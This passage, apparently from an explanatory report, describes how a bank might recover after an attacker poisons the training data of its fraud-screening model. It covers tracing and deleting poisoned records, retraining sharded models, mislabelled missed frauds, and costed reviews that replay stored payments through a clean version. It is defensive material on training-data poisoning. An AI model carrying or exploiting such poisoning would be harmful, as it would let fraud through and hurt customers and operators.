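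The bank needs clean data to train a new model. If it can trace the poisoned records, it can delete only those. Otherwise, it may have to discard all data collected since the attack began, including nine months of genuine information about recent fraud. If the bank had 1,000 models trained on separate slices of the data, deleting 250 traced records would require retraining at most 250 models.

Deleting the attacker's records may not be enough, because frauds that the sabotaged screen missed and nobody reported will still be in the data, labelled as legitimate. The longer the attack lasted, the more of them there will be. Any other model trained on the screen's decisions may have learned the same errors.

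To find past mistakes, the bank can run the stored payments through the clean version and investigate those that it blocks but the live screen passed. Even two untampered versions disagree on some payments, so the bank will also have to investigate payments that the sabotage didn't affect. If there are 50 such payments a day and each takes ten minutes, they add 425 hours of work for the 51-day attack and 2,275 hours for the 273-day attack. The second figure is more than a year's work for one person, even though the longer attack let fewer frauds through.

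Customers will already have reported most of those frauds, so the review is mainly useful for finding accounts under invented names. Even when the bank finds an old fraud, the thief has had months to move the money. In a system that refuses loans or reads X-rays, people may not know that an error harmed them, and the review may be the only way to find them. The operator can do the review only if it has kept the inputs, and it may have deleted the earliest ones because of privacy rules or a policy of deleting old data.
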